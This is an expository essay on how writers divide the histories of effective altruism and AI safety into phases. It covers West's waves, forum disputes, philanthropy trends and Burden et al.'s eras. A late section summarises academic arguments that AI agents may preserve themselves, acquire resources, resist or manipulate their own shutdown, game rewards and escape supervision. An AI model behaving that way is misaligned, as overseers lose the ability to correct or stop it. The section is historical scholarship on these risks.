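# How writers divide the history of AI safety and effective altruism into phases

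## What is being divided, and what does it mean to call part of it a wave?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Both took shape after 2000, with many of the same people in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Since about 2020, writers have tried to divide their history into waves, eras or paradigms. Many of these writers took part in the history they describe. They disagree about where one phase ends and the next begins, and some also say how people in the field should behave now that a new phase has begun.

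MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of effective altruism's founders, wrote the closest thing it has to an official definition. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) describes an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with given resources, and a practical one, using the findings to improve the world. As a working hypothesis, MacAskill takes "the good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition doesn't require anyone to give up a share of their income, and in a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 percent wanted it to include no such requirement. A wide range of work therefore fits. For 2016 alone, MacAskill credits the community with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria with bednets, sparing 360 million hens from cages, and helping to make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research. Effective altruists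 call each problem they work on a cause area, and much of the argument over phases is about which cause area dominated and when.

AI safety is harder to define. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from a simple account on which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find this account appealing, but it conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. Writers who divide the field's history into phases are mostly concerned with a narrower subject, catastrophe from advanced AI. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write the history of this narrower field, which they call "AI existential safety". It aims to prevent AI from posing risks comparable in moral weight to human extinction, or worse. An existential risk is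 a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The central technical problem of AI existential safety is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

### Shared people, money and forums

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, belongs to both histories. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to cost-effective charities. He also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford group under the philosopher Nick Bostrom that pioneered the systematic study of existential risk. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was one of the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a blog that FHI helped to start in 2006, and spoke at FHI's 2008 conference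 on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg worked at FHI and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. But there is other evidence of the overlap. Ord and Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, both endorsed the definition of effective altruism that MacAskill drew up for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's umbrella charity.

Yudkowsky built a forum partly to find colleagues. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had tried to teach people on a mailing list to reason better, given up, and gone off to do AI safety research directly. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he returned to teaching the rationality skills he thought such research required, hoping to create a culture that would keep producing researchers. This led to LessWrong, a community blog that became one of the main places where people discussed AI risk. Transformer's *The perils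 of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world in this way escaped some of academia's burdens but may also have lost some of its strengths.

Much of the money also came from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which advises a foundation committed to effective altruist principles and made AI safety a focus area in 2016. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to Yudkowsky's institute. In 2018 it gave FHI £13.3 million, and Sandberg reports that the donation behind this grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX became a second large source in 2022, but its funding ended the same year when the exchange failed.

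*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study of these groups, treats them as a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its evidence comes from web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The description seems right for the part of effective altruism that works on AI, but it fits the people who distribute bednets much less well.

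People in AI safety and effective altruism can also have different reasons for their work. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, has drawn many effective altruists towards AI, but people can worry about AI without being longtermists. Suppose someone puts the chance of superintelligence within a decade at 50 percent, and the chance that it then kills everyone at 5 percent. That implies a 2.5 percent chance of human extinction from a machine built within ten years, which is reason enough to act for anyone who cares about people now alive.

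### The events in order

The dates below come mainly from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, and from what founders and organisations have published about themselves.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| 2005 | Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
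| February or March 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| November 2009 | Toby Ord and William MacAskill launch Giving What We Can |
| December 2011 | Seventeen people choose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism", and with it the movement's name |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the risks of machines much cleverer than people |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces itself as a non-profit research company |
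| October 2017 | MacAskill proposes the word "longtermism" |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments |
| November 2023 | Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agree the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit; OpenAI's board tries to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and fails |
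| 16 April 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |
| 2025 | Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad bring out the anthology *Essays on Longtermism* |

Accounts differ on some dates, though the differences matter little. Burden et al. date the Singularity Institute's change of name to 2012, while *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, gives 2013. LessWrong dates its own beginning to February 2009, but the EA Forum dates it to early March. MacAskill remembers the vote on the movement's name as being on 3 December 2011, while *Timeline of effective altruism* gives 5 December.

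A more serious difficulty is that an event can have a precise date when the change it represents does not. In October 2017, for example, MacAskill gave the name "longtermism" to a cluster of views that people already held and had been describing, rather clumsily, as an interest in reducing existential risk. He first defined it as the view that effects on the very long-run future are the most important determinant of the value of our actions, but by November 2021 he had settled on the milder claim that influencing that future for the better is *a* key priority. Anyone who uses 2017 to date the rise of the idea, rather than the word, therefore needs further evidence.

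*Superintelligence* has a similar problem. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest. Sandberg describes an early manuscript circulating at a conference in January 2011, at about the time FHI began to make AI its main subject. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers that year and the next. The change therefore came to insiders about three years before the book was published in 2014, which is when it reached outsiders.

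Even a founding document's wording can differ slightly between copies. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted OpenAI's announcement for the Future of Life Institute, and in that copy the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's own website (OpenAI, 2015) has only "as possible" there, without the word "safely", which makes the difference relevant to a history of AI safety.

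### What a division into phases claims

Periodising a history means dividing it into stretches of time, each with its own character. Anyone who does this makes three claims: that there is a boundary at a certain date, that some feature of the history changed there, and that the new feature then became dominant. The three are easy to mistake for one because a writer who uses a phrase like "the longtermist era" makes them all at once.

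*A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and research posted on LessWrong, reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national and international bodies turned "a one-donor field" into an increasingly governmental one. Here the boundary is 2023, the feature is the source of funding, and dominance means that governments pay more than philanthropists. Any one of these parts could be wrong while the others were right. Governments might have started paying in 2023 but still contributed less than philanthropists, so the funding would have changed without governments dominating it. Or their share might have grown gradually over many years, so that they dominate now but there is no good reason to choose a particular year as the boundary.

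The choice of feature also moves the boundary. In the same analysis, funding and scientific attention diverge widely. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, gets about 37 times the attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, whereas in AI governance funding outpaced publications. Someone who divides the history by grants will therefore put the lines in different places from someone who divides it by papers, and neither is wrong, because they are dividing different things.

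Dominance is probably the least clear of the three, since it depends on a measure that writers often don't state. The measure could be money, headcount, what newcomers read first, or what people argue about at conferences. An effective altruist in Oxford and one who gives to malaria charities from a town with no local group may honestly give quite different accounts of what the movement mostly does.

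Participants often add a fourth, normative claim that the new phase calls for different conduct. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose scheme has three waves, holds that the third requires sociopolitical thinking, his term for historically grounded reasoning about the large forces that move societies and states. This kind of claim does not follow from the other three. Suppose that governments now pay for most AI safety work. One private donor might decide to fund policy advocacy, because officials control the larger sums. Another might decide to fund whatever no government will touch. The two donors can agree on every date and still disagree about where extra money does the most good. A field's dominant concern may also be a mistake, in which case the right response to the new phase would be to resist it.

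Many of these schemes include advice, which is not surprising given that participants write them. MacAskill calls his own definition of effective altruism a piece of engineering. He wanted it to match what effective altruists do, but also to be a concept that would improve the world if people took it up. A participant who announces that a third wave has begun may likewise be partly describing what has happened and partly trying to improve what happens next, so a reader has to ask which sentences are meant as description.

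### Waves, life stages and paradigms

Writers' terms for phases carry different assumptions. A wave is a period in which one set of aims, people or methods dominates, while earlier waves may continue alongside it. The metaphor comes from histories of feminism, as an effective altruist acknowledged when applying it to the movement in 2023, and historians of feminism have criticised it themselves. Giving What We Can is an example of an early wave continuing. The society had 64 members a year after its launch. MacAskill put the number of pledgers at over 3,500 in 2019, and the society's own count has since reached 9,646. People kept pledging money to charity after many effective altruists turned to AI, which is consistent with a new wave because a new wave requires only that something else comes to dominate.

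A life stage is a stronger idea. It belongs to a single thing that grows up and ages, so the stages come in a fixed order and don't repeat. Some institutions fit this pattern. Sandberg's history of FHI has the headings "Early days", "Maturation" and "Final Years". FHI started with three salaried researchers besides the director and had around 40 staff just before the pandemic. The Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, and it closed in 2024. It is much less obvious that a movement without clear edges can have a youth and a maturity. If effective altruists went back to global health as their main cause, a writer using waves could add another wave, but a writer using life stages would have to explain how the movement had become young again.

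Paradigm is the strongest of the three words. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used it to mean the concepts and practices that a group of researchers share, so a paradigm shift changes which problems and answers they consider good. Burden et al. write that the 2000s brought a "paradigm shift" in thought about AI risk, from speculative futurism to more rigorous reasoning with tools from decision theory and Bayesian probability. Researchers began to model an AI system as a rational agent that maximises expected value, and to ask what such an agent would do with a badly chosen goal. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because its only goal is to make paperclips.

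This was certainly a change in method, though perhaps not quite a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense. In his standard cases, such as the move from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's, one established science replaces another. Before 2000, this field had hardly any established practice to replace. Burden et al. themselves quote Alan Turing's admission, in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. The change they describe looks more like a field acquiring its first paradigm than exchanging one for another.

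## How have writers divided the history of effective altruism?

In 2022, shortly before FTX failed, an effective altruist wrote on the movement's discussion site that a third wave was coming. The author compared the movement to a person growing up. In its "infancy", before 2011, several groups developed side by side, including the charity evaluator GiveWell (2007), Giving What We Can (2009) and the readers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. People in these groups sometimes met, but they had no common name until the Centre for Effective Altruism was founded in 2011. That year, GiveWell also started the project that later became Open Philanthropy. The author counted the following decade as the movement's "youth" and thought that "adulthood" had begun in 2021 or 2022.

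Adulthood meant more money and more outside attention. The author expected a sustained increase in the money the movement directed, perhaps two to five times, but admitted to not having dug into the data. The author reasoned that a movement needs money, talented people and a way to turn both into working projects, and that whichever is scarcest limits the rest. Grant-makers already had lists of ideas they wanted to fund and, in the short term, more money than projects to spend it on, so the author concluded that the shortage had to be of people or of the ability to put people and money to use. MacAskill had just published a book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, and the author thought the publicity would make the imbalance worse, because a donor can give at once while a newcomer needs years to build relevant skills.

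The author therefore advised committed effective altruists to apply for jobs in the movement or start organisations, and people already running organisations to think about expanding them. The old habit of watching costs might have to give way to ambition. The author was more nervous about the movement's leaders, who would have to decide whether to welcome people with different causes and levels of commitment or to keep a small core with strict norms. The author named Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as one of the leaders who needed to take extra care.

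After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the author added a note that funding now looked markedly weaker and that parts of the post might no longer apply. There was reason to doubt the word "sustained" even before the fraud came to light. A commenter had already pointed out that the money committed to the movement's causes almost tripled from 2020 to 2021, then lost about half of that gain as cryptocurrencies fell, which left it at about twice the 2020 level. Much of the money belonged to a few people whose wealth was in cryptocurrency or Facebook shares. A phase defined by money could therefore end for reasons that had little to do with what most effective altruists thought or did.

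### Ben West's scheme

Ben West, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, proposed a different division on 17 June 2023. The EA Forum's *EA Strategy Fortnight* (2023) lists his post among the contributions to a push for public discussion of strategy that ran from 12 to 24 June. It's short and mostly consists of a table, which looks like this with the wording slightly simplified:

| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
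|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2017 | 2017–2023 | 2023 onward |
| Main constraint | Money | Talent | Unknown |
| Main call to action | Donate to effective charities | Change career | Unknown |
| Main audience | Middle- and upper-class people | University students and people early in their careers | Unknown |
| Flagship cause | Global health and development | Longtermism | Unknown |
| Hubs, most important first | Oxford, San Francisco Bay Area, perhaps Berlin | San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, London, Washington DC, Boston | Unknown |

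The first three rows after the dates describe roughly one change. As a movement's main shortage shifts from money to talent, it goes from asking people with money to donate to asking students to plan their careers around its problems. The flagship cause is a separate matter, because effective altruists could have looked for talented people to work on malaria, and some did.

West called the boundaries vague and somewhat arbitrary, and pointed out that he had come to effective altruism through animal welfare, which isn't in the table. He started the second wave in 2017, when the word "longtermism" was coined, a choice he also described as arbitrary. Since the views were older than the word, the date is best taken as a convenient marker, and it doesn't explain why the call to change careers should have begun in the same year.

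West said that if he had to date the start of the third wave, he might choose 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in AI experiments. He wasn't sure that a third wave had begun, since people often overestimate how unusual their own circumstances are. But the present looked different to him from the middle of 2022. FTX's collapse, a fall in Meta's shares and a general market downturn had left the movement with much less money, and AI safety had become relatively mainstream.

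The first reason was already weakening when West published it. He noted that Meta's shares had recovered since he first wrote the post. A commenter added that they were still 26 percent below their peak but higher than at any time since January 2022, and that the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, was about $7 billion below its peak. Leaving FTX aside, the commenter thought the total was about the same as before, and was willing to bet that the movement had more money committed to it than during roughly the first 70 percent of the second wave. If that is right, a shortage of money didn't distinguish 2023 from most of the years before it, and the case for a new wave depended mainly on AI.

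West was cautious about AI as well. Famous people had endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and most of them then lost interest. If public concern lasted this time, though, he thought effective altruism would be in a new situation, where worries about AI were common and people who knew the subject might be invited into important discussions. The field might also be less neglected, which matters to effective altruists because one more person or dollar usually achieves less on a problem many others already work on.

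He credited MacAskill with the idea that effective altruism had been through waves and was entering a third. He added that MacAskill's framing was slightly different, but didn't say how. JWS, a regular on the same site, named the post among the best of 2023 and thought it had come at exactly the right time.

### What the third wave might have been

West filled the empty column with three scenarios. He chose them to show the wide range of possibilities and did not present them as the most likely.

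In West's "politics and civil society" scenario, the public wants heavy regulation of AI and the technical problems are relatively easy, so political will is the scarce resource. Effective altruists work to persuade voters in the United States and the European Union, and a typical project is a grassroots petition for a moratorium on AI. West borrowed an analogy from MacAskill, that effective altruism is to AI safety as the Quakers were to the abolition of slavery. The Quakers, a small religious society, took up abolition early, and millions of people who had no wish to become Quakers later joined the cause.

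"Forefront of weirdness" starts from the same success but draws a different lesson. AI safety becomes respectable and separates from effective altruism. The people who used to work on AI safety move to subjects that most of the public still finds too strange to discuss, such as whether digital minds can have experiences, or acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate or affect one another. The movement needs more research and asks people to do it, so it keeps recruiting at universities.

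In the last scenario, AI safety again leaves effective altruism, but its advocates leave too, and the people who remain return to something like the first wave. Money is scarce, and the movement again mainly asks the middle and upper classes for donations. However, West makes animal welfare the flagship cause instead of global health.

AI safety outgrows effective altruism in the second and third of these and, by the MacAskill analogy, it might in the first as well. West had assumed that effective altruism would still be a single movement when its third wave came. A commenter questioned this and described two ways the movement might break up. The people drawn to strange new questions and those who wanted to return to charity could amicably decide that they would do better apart, or further scandals and a loss of confidence in the central organisations could drive people away. Another commenter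 favoured a planned separation, in which each cause would have its own organisation and public identity, and effective altruism would teach the tools for choosing between causes.

West's first two waves lasted seven and six years, so one commenter asked whether to expect a fourth around 2030. The commenter compared the situation to a board game in which the scoring rules change about every seven turns. A player who puts everything into what scores now will be badly placed after the next change, so it would be safer to keep at least a little of each resource, including those, such as public support, that seem to matter little at the moment. This advice seems sensible even if the seven-year interval is a coincidence, which it could easily be with only two waves as evidence.

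### Disputes over the boundaries

Several commenters accepted the waves but disagreed about where they began and ended. One would have split the second wave in two. In the first part, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, became prominent, the movement worried about a lack of talent, and Open Philanthropy made funding easier to get. Longtermism took over only in the second part, when FTX arrived and MacAskill published his book. This makes the longtermist wave very short, which the commenter thought was accurate because the FTX crisis and alarm about AI had either ended it or changed it substantially.

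The amendment seems like an improvement. It separates the shift in what the movement asked people to do from the shift in what it asked them to work on, both of which West's table dates to 2017. It also relies less on the word "longtermism". Another commenter thought that the second wave had always been mainly about existential risk, and less about the broader concern for the long-term future.

The commenter who wanted to split the second wave in two also suggested adding a row for prominent thinkers. The commenter observed that in other movements, new people usually lead each new wave. In effective altruism, some of the same names recurred: Ord was in both the first and the longtermist lists, and MacAskill was in both the careers and the longtermist lists. The lists were admittedly very incomplete. Still, if much of the leadership stayed the same as its emphasis changed, the waves may partly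 reflect a few people changing their minds.

The start of the third wave caused more disagreement. One commenter put it at around 10 November 2022, when the staff of FTX's Future Fund resigned and it became clear that FTX had misled its customers. The commenter argued that West had left out the most important loss, trust. Effective altruists now had fewer potential allies and less hope of becoming a mass movement, the commenter said, and scandals over the next few months made things worse. Another commenter, who had co-written a study of public opinion, replied that FTX didn't seem to have greatly affected the movement's public image, and the first commenter partly conceded. Few people had heard of effective altruism to begin with. The first commenter now argued that FTX had destroyed effective altruists' own story of rising wealth and influence, and that opponents might yet use the movement's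 connection to FTX in a fight over AI regulation.

FTX's collapse in November 2022 was mainly a crisis inside the movement, whereas the pause letter of March 2023 was part of a change in the world outside it. A commenter in the discussion pointed out that the scheme as a whole mixes these two kinds of change. Longtermism changed how effective altruists spent money and what they talked about, but almost nobody else noticed. Public alarm about AI would have been a large event even if effective altruism had never existed. The commenter wanted the waves to consistently describe either the movement or its surroundings. November 2022 is the better boundary for waves that describe the movement. For waves that describe its surroundings, March 2023 works, but so does November 2022, because ChatGPT was released that month.

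One commenter suggested looking for waves within each cause. Work on future people went from extinction risks to a broader longtermism and then, the commenter guessed, back to AI. Animal advocates began with farmed land animals and later included invertebrates and wild animals. The commenter hoped that work on people alive today would move from poverty and physical health towards life satisfaction. These sequences have different turning points, so 2017 might have no particular significance for an animal advocate. The commenter also thought that the movement as a whole had gone from asking which cause was best to promoting one answer, longtermism.

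Commenters also disagreed about whether the movement's leaders had brought about the second wave. One, who remembered being interviewed for a strategic review by the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought that the leaders had chosen the first transition deliberately, while events imposed the second. This commenter said that the review had led to a reorganisation of the centre, and that Giving What We Can had widened its pledge from health and poverty to any cause. Someone else then looked up the reasons that the centre gave for its reorganisation in February 2017, which were mostly administrative. The centre wanted its teams to coordinate better, had dropped a service for advising wealthy donors because it moved less money than expected, and was transferring some research to groups at Oxford. None of these sounded like a decision to favour students, careers or longtermism. The first commenter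 accepted the correction and allowed that the pledge might have changed before the review. The leaders may still have planned the transition, but one person's memory of some interviews is weak evidence that they did.

### After the retreat

In an October 2025 essay on effective altruism and advanced AI, MacAskill rejected two answers to West's question about what should come next. One was that effective altruism had become a legacy movement, which had done its work and could hand over to others. The other was that it should go back to its classic causes, which is close to West's last scenario.

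MacAskill discussed his alternative in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. According to a summary by the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, he argued that effective altruists have the habits of mind needed for the neglected problems around superintelligence. They care about how many are affected, try to see things as they are, and have an appetite for weird ideas without being contrarian for the sake of it. On this view, a way of thinking continues from phase to phase, whatever the main cause is. MacAskill has a professional interest in the subject, since, as 80,000 Hours notes, he works at Forethought, a non-profit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI.

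He also thought the movement was recovering. According to Wiblin's summary, charitable giving through the movement's channels rose by 40 to 50 percent in a year, to about $1.8 billion, and the community grew by about 20 percent. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported similar growth in the number of people engaging with its programmes in 2025, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024.

A month after the interview, Matt Reardon, who has advised people on their careers at 80,000 Hours, described this recovery as the movement's second rise, following a first rise and a retreat. He wrote on the EA Forum that in 2022 anyone with a plausible idea could get funding, move to the Bay Area and start work. The retreat came after FTX collapsed, but Reardon didn't think the collapse had caused all of it. He thought it had sped up two trends that were already under way. The movement was becoming more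 professional, with salaries, offices and staff who didn't need to share its philosophy, and its members were agreeing that AI mattered more than anything else. These trends helped each other because, for example, an accountant can balance the books of an AI safety charity without having thought about animal suffering or expected value.

By March 2026, in Reardon's account, the movement was rising again with the help of another start-up, the AI company Anthropic, whose founders had committed to giving away most of their wealth. He saw some of the old dangers in this, with worries about an AI bubble in place of the 2022 worries about a cryptocurrency bubble. He thought the biggest difference was in how effective altruists now saw themselves and their movement. FTX had advertised its connection with effective altruism, while Anthropic was evasive about its own. Reardon wanted effective altruists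 to stop being embarrassed and to teach newcomers the whole philosophy again, from first principles. His post was also partly a recruitment notice, since he was looking for a co-founder for a project to revive local groups.

West describes one dominant aim giving way to another, while Reardon describes the same movement gaining and losing confidence, largely as its rich supporters do. Reardon also gives a good reason to doubt that November 2022 is a clean boundary. If professionalisation and the agreement on AI were both under way before FTX collapsed, the collapse sped up an existing change and made it more visible.

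Not everyone who commented on Reardon's post felt that they were rising. One commenter, who doesn't work on AI, gave Forethought as an example of what had changed. The commenter said it had once been a foundation for research on how to do good in general, and had paid for dozens of doctoral students from many fields to join a fellowship and spend a month together in Oxford. Now it concentrated on superintelligence and seemed mostly to support its own staff. The commenter asked why anyone working on something else should still take part in effective altruism if it had settled on AI safety as its answer.

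The commenter also wrote that funding for other causes had "dried up". Someone replied that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had added $175 million to an existing $100 million for GiveWell in 2026, and that Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give, had moved $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. The commenter agreed that "dried up" was an overstatement but thought they both had a point. That seems fair, because a malaria charity can receive more money than ever while someone who works on malaria finds hardly anyone to discuss it with at an effective altruist conference.

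### Two movements under one name

Bouchard (2026), in *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0*, divided the movement into only two phases. The first, before 2013, focused on global poverty, and the second, after 2017, emphasized AI, longtermism and existential risk. The years between belong to neither phase, which is perhaps more realistic than a sharp boundary. Bouchard credits Daniel Frank, a board member of Giving What We Can Canada, with using the terms "EA 1.0" and "EA 2.0" earlier, in 2022.

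The distinction is meant to help resolve arguments in which the two sides are discussing different parts of effective altruism. For example, a critic might complain that effective altruists have poor evidence for their forecasts about superintelligence, and a defender might answer that GiveWell reads the research carefully and relies on randomised trials. Both may be right, because the critic is talking about EA 2.0 and the defender about EA 1.0. Bouchard thinks EA 1.0 still exists within the movement and may have grown, even though its share has fallen from all of effective altruism to perhaps half or less.

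"All" is probably too high. Someone who replied to Frank wondered whether the movement had always been about both, and cited a survey by 80,000 Hours, one of the movement's central organisations, in which 34 percent of its members intended to give to reducing existential risk. If the survey comes from the early years, as the reply implies, a third of those members already partly belonged to EA 2.0.

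Bouchard's post had a score of –14 on the site, and readers objected to more than its terminology. Bouchard openly favours EA 1.0 and opposes EA 2.0, and also alleged that Leverage Research, which organised the first EA Summit in 2013, was a cult that had taken over the movement. Larks, a commenter, denied that there had been a takeover, and Hugh P objected that Bouchard had given no real reason to connect Leverage with EA 2.0. Chris Leong thought the neutral terms and the criticism belonged in separate posts. Another reader, dan.pandori, preferred the terms "global health" and "longtermism" because they describe what they refer to. Bouchard answered that many people who work on AI safety aren't longtermists. This is a good reason not to call the second phase "longtermism", and it applies to West's table too.

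### A third wave of donors

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, used "third wave" in another sense. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), it refers to the fortunes that AI companies were about to release to charity. She was writing about American giving as a whole, so her third wave has little in common with West's, but it would still affect effective altruism directly. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake that she valued at about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth, and the company matches its employees' donations on generous terms.

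Ransohoff put the total at about $370 billion. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that observers expect the money to flow mainly through two channels, the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has lived through the change that West described. The Next Web reports that he joined more than a decade ago to work on global public health and was sceptical of the organisation's interest in AI, but he now thinks its early bets on AI have turned out well.

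Semafor's headline figure of $40 billion a year assumes that donors will spend a tenth of the assets annually, which gives $37 billion. A reply to Ransohoff, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, accepts a tenth as a reasonable guess but warns that everything depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies. An earlier estimate valued the OpenAI Foundation's same 26 percent at $130 billion. The reply also finds more continuity with earlier philanthropy than Ransohoff does. Another critique, *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth*, calls the whole forecast speculative and urges the new donors not to overlook people who have spent their lives on slow policy change.

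If a tenth of the $37 billion went each year to causes that effective altruists favour, the total would roughly triple from the $1.8 billion in Wiblin's summary. That is within the range of two to five times expected in the 2022 post. The post's other condition was that the increase should last, and a fall in the value of two companies could still prevent that.

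## How have scholars divided the history of AI safety and existential risk research?

Effective altruists have mostly divided their movement's history by changes in its money, causes and confidence. Academics who study AI safety and existential risk have focused more on how researchers argued, what they counted as evidence and which values they took for granted. Two of the academics' schemes come from the same circle. Burden et al. wrote one for a book from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and SJ Beard, who co-wrote the other, wrote the book's afterword.

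### From speculation to experiment

Burden et al. divide the history of AI existential safety into three eras by method. People first speculated about very intelligent machines, then reasoned formally about idealised agents, and finally began running experiments on real AI systems.

The era of speculation lasted until about 2000. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity. Since this would include designing machines, it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". In 1993, Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, and thought it might end in human extinction. Ray Kurzweil predicted it would come in 2045 and looked forward to it. The astronomer Martin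 Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the visionary fringe, or beyond it. Burden et al. consider his scepticism reasonable, since nobody yet had a formal framework or observations to support such claims.

The second era began in the 2000s with the turn to models of rational agents. One example is Bostrom's paperclip machine, which is hard to make safe. Suppose its designers ask it to make only a million paperclips and then shut down. The machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, and each recount makes it slightly more probable that it has done its job, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. Readers can follow the argument without knowing how to build such a machine, because it assumes only that the machine maximises expected utility.

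This kind of reasoning also led Steve Omohundro to propose that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, an idea that Bostrom developed under the name "instrumental convergence". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis adds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily have better values. Nate Soares and colleagues then showed how hard it is to give such an agent an off switch. If it values being shut down less than continuing, it will resist, and if it values shutdown more, it will try to make its overseers press the button. If its designers make it indifferent between the two, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown if they fail.

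Burden et al. end this era with *Superintelligence* in 2014, although they include the paper on off switches, which came out in 2015. The overlap is minor, but it shows that researchers didn't drop formal reasoning when the book appeared.

The change that followed had a technical cause. From 2012, better hardware allowed researchers to train much larger neural networks, which soon recognised images, played Atari games and beat champions at Go. Burden et al. give inconsistent figures for how quickly the computing power used for leading systems grew. They write that it doubled every 3.4 months after 2012, but the caption to their graph gives 5.7 months until about 2015 and 9.9 months after that. Even the slowest of these rates is much faster than the earlier one, which was a doubling about every two years.

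Bostrom's book brought money and people into the field, and deep learning gave researchers systems to test and a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Jan Leike and colleagues put learning algorithms in simple simulated environments to see whether they would, for example, cause harmful side effects or earn a high score without doing what their designers wanted. The best algorithms of the time did badly. Other researchers looked inside neural networks and found parts that detect curves or dogs' heads. Measurements also gave forecasters better evidence than Good's argument. Researchers found that if a language model's size, training data and computing power all grow by a factor of *x*, its performance improves by a factor of *x* raised to some constant power between 0 and 1. If that constant were 0.1, a thousandfold increase would double performance.

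Besides running experiments, researchers in this era re-examined the old arguments. AI Impacts, a research group, studied the history of technology and found that sudden leaps were rare. Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI might consist of many narrow services instead of a single general agent. Ben Garfinkel questioned whether we can predict what people will actually build from what most possible AI systems would do. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, but engineers don't choose a combination at random. Burden et al. think the case for existential risk survives these objections and is stronger for having faced them. People made and answered the objections largely by argument rather than experiment, as they would have in the 2000s.

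Not all of the new technical proposals were well tested either. Iterated amplification breaks a task too hard for people to supervise into parts they can check. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Burden et al. say that both have better reasons behind them than most machine-learning techniques but less evidence from existing problems. They also name an outright exception, MIRI's "embedded agency" research, which looks for a mathematical account of how an agent relates to the world it is part of. Their claim that the third era is more varied is better supported than their claim that it is empirical.

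*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a later academic account, places the turn to technical work differently. It traces AI safety from the philosophy of Bostrom and Yudkowsky to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned their worries into five technical problems: how to stop a system from causing side effects, gaming its reward, escaping effective supervision, exploring dangerously, or failing when conditions differ from its training. The 2016 paper is a good marker for when the field had a list of problems that a machine-learning researcher could take up without first reading *Superintelligence*. It is a weaker one for the start of experiments, because researchers still had to produce results on those problems.

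Older lines of work also tend to last longer than a division into eras suggests. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists no events after 2017 for reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people will approve of. But papers on it continue until 2025 under a newer name, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The genealogy lists only one event in 2024 for agent foundations, the mathematical tradition that includes embedded agency. MIRI changed direction that year, but researchers still publish on agent foundations.

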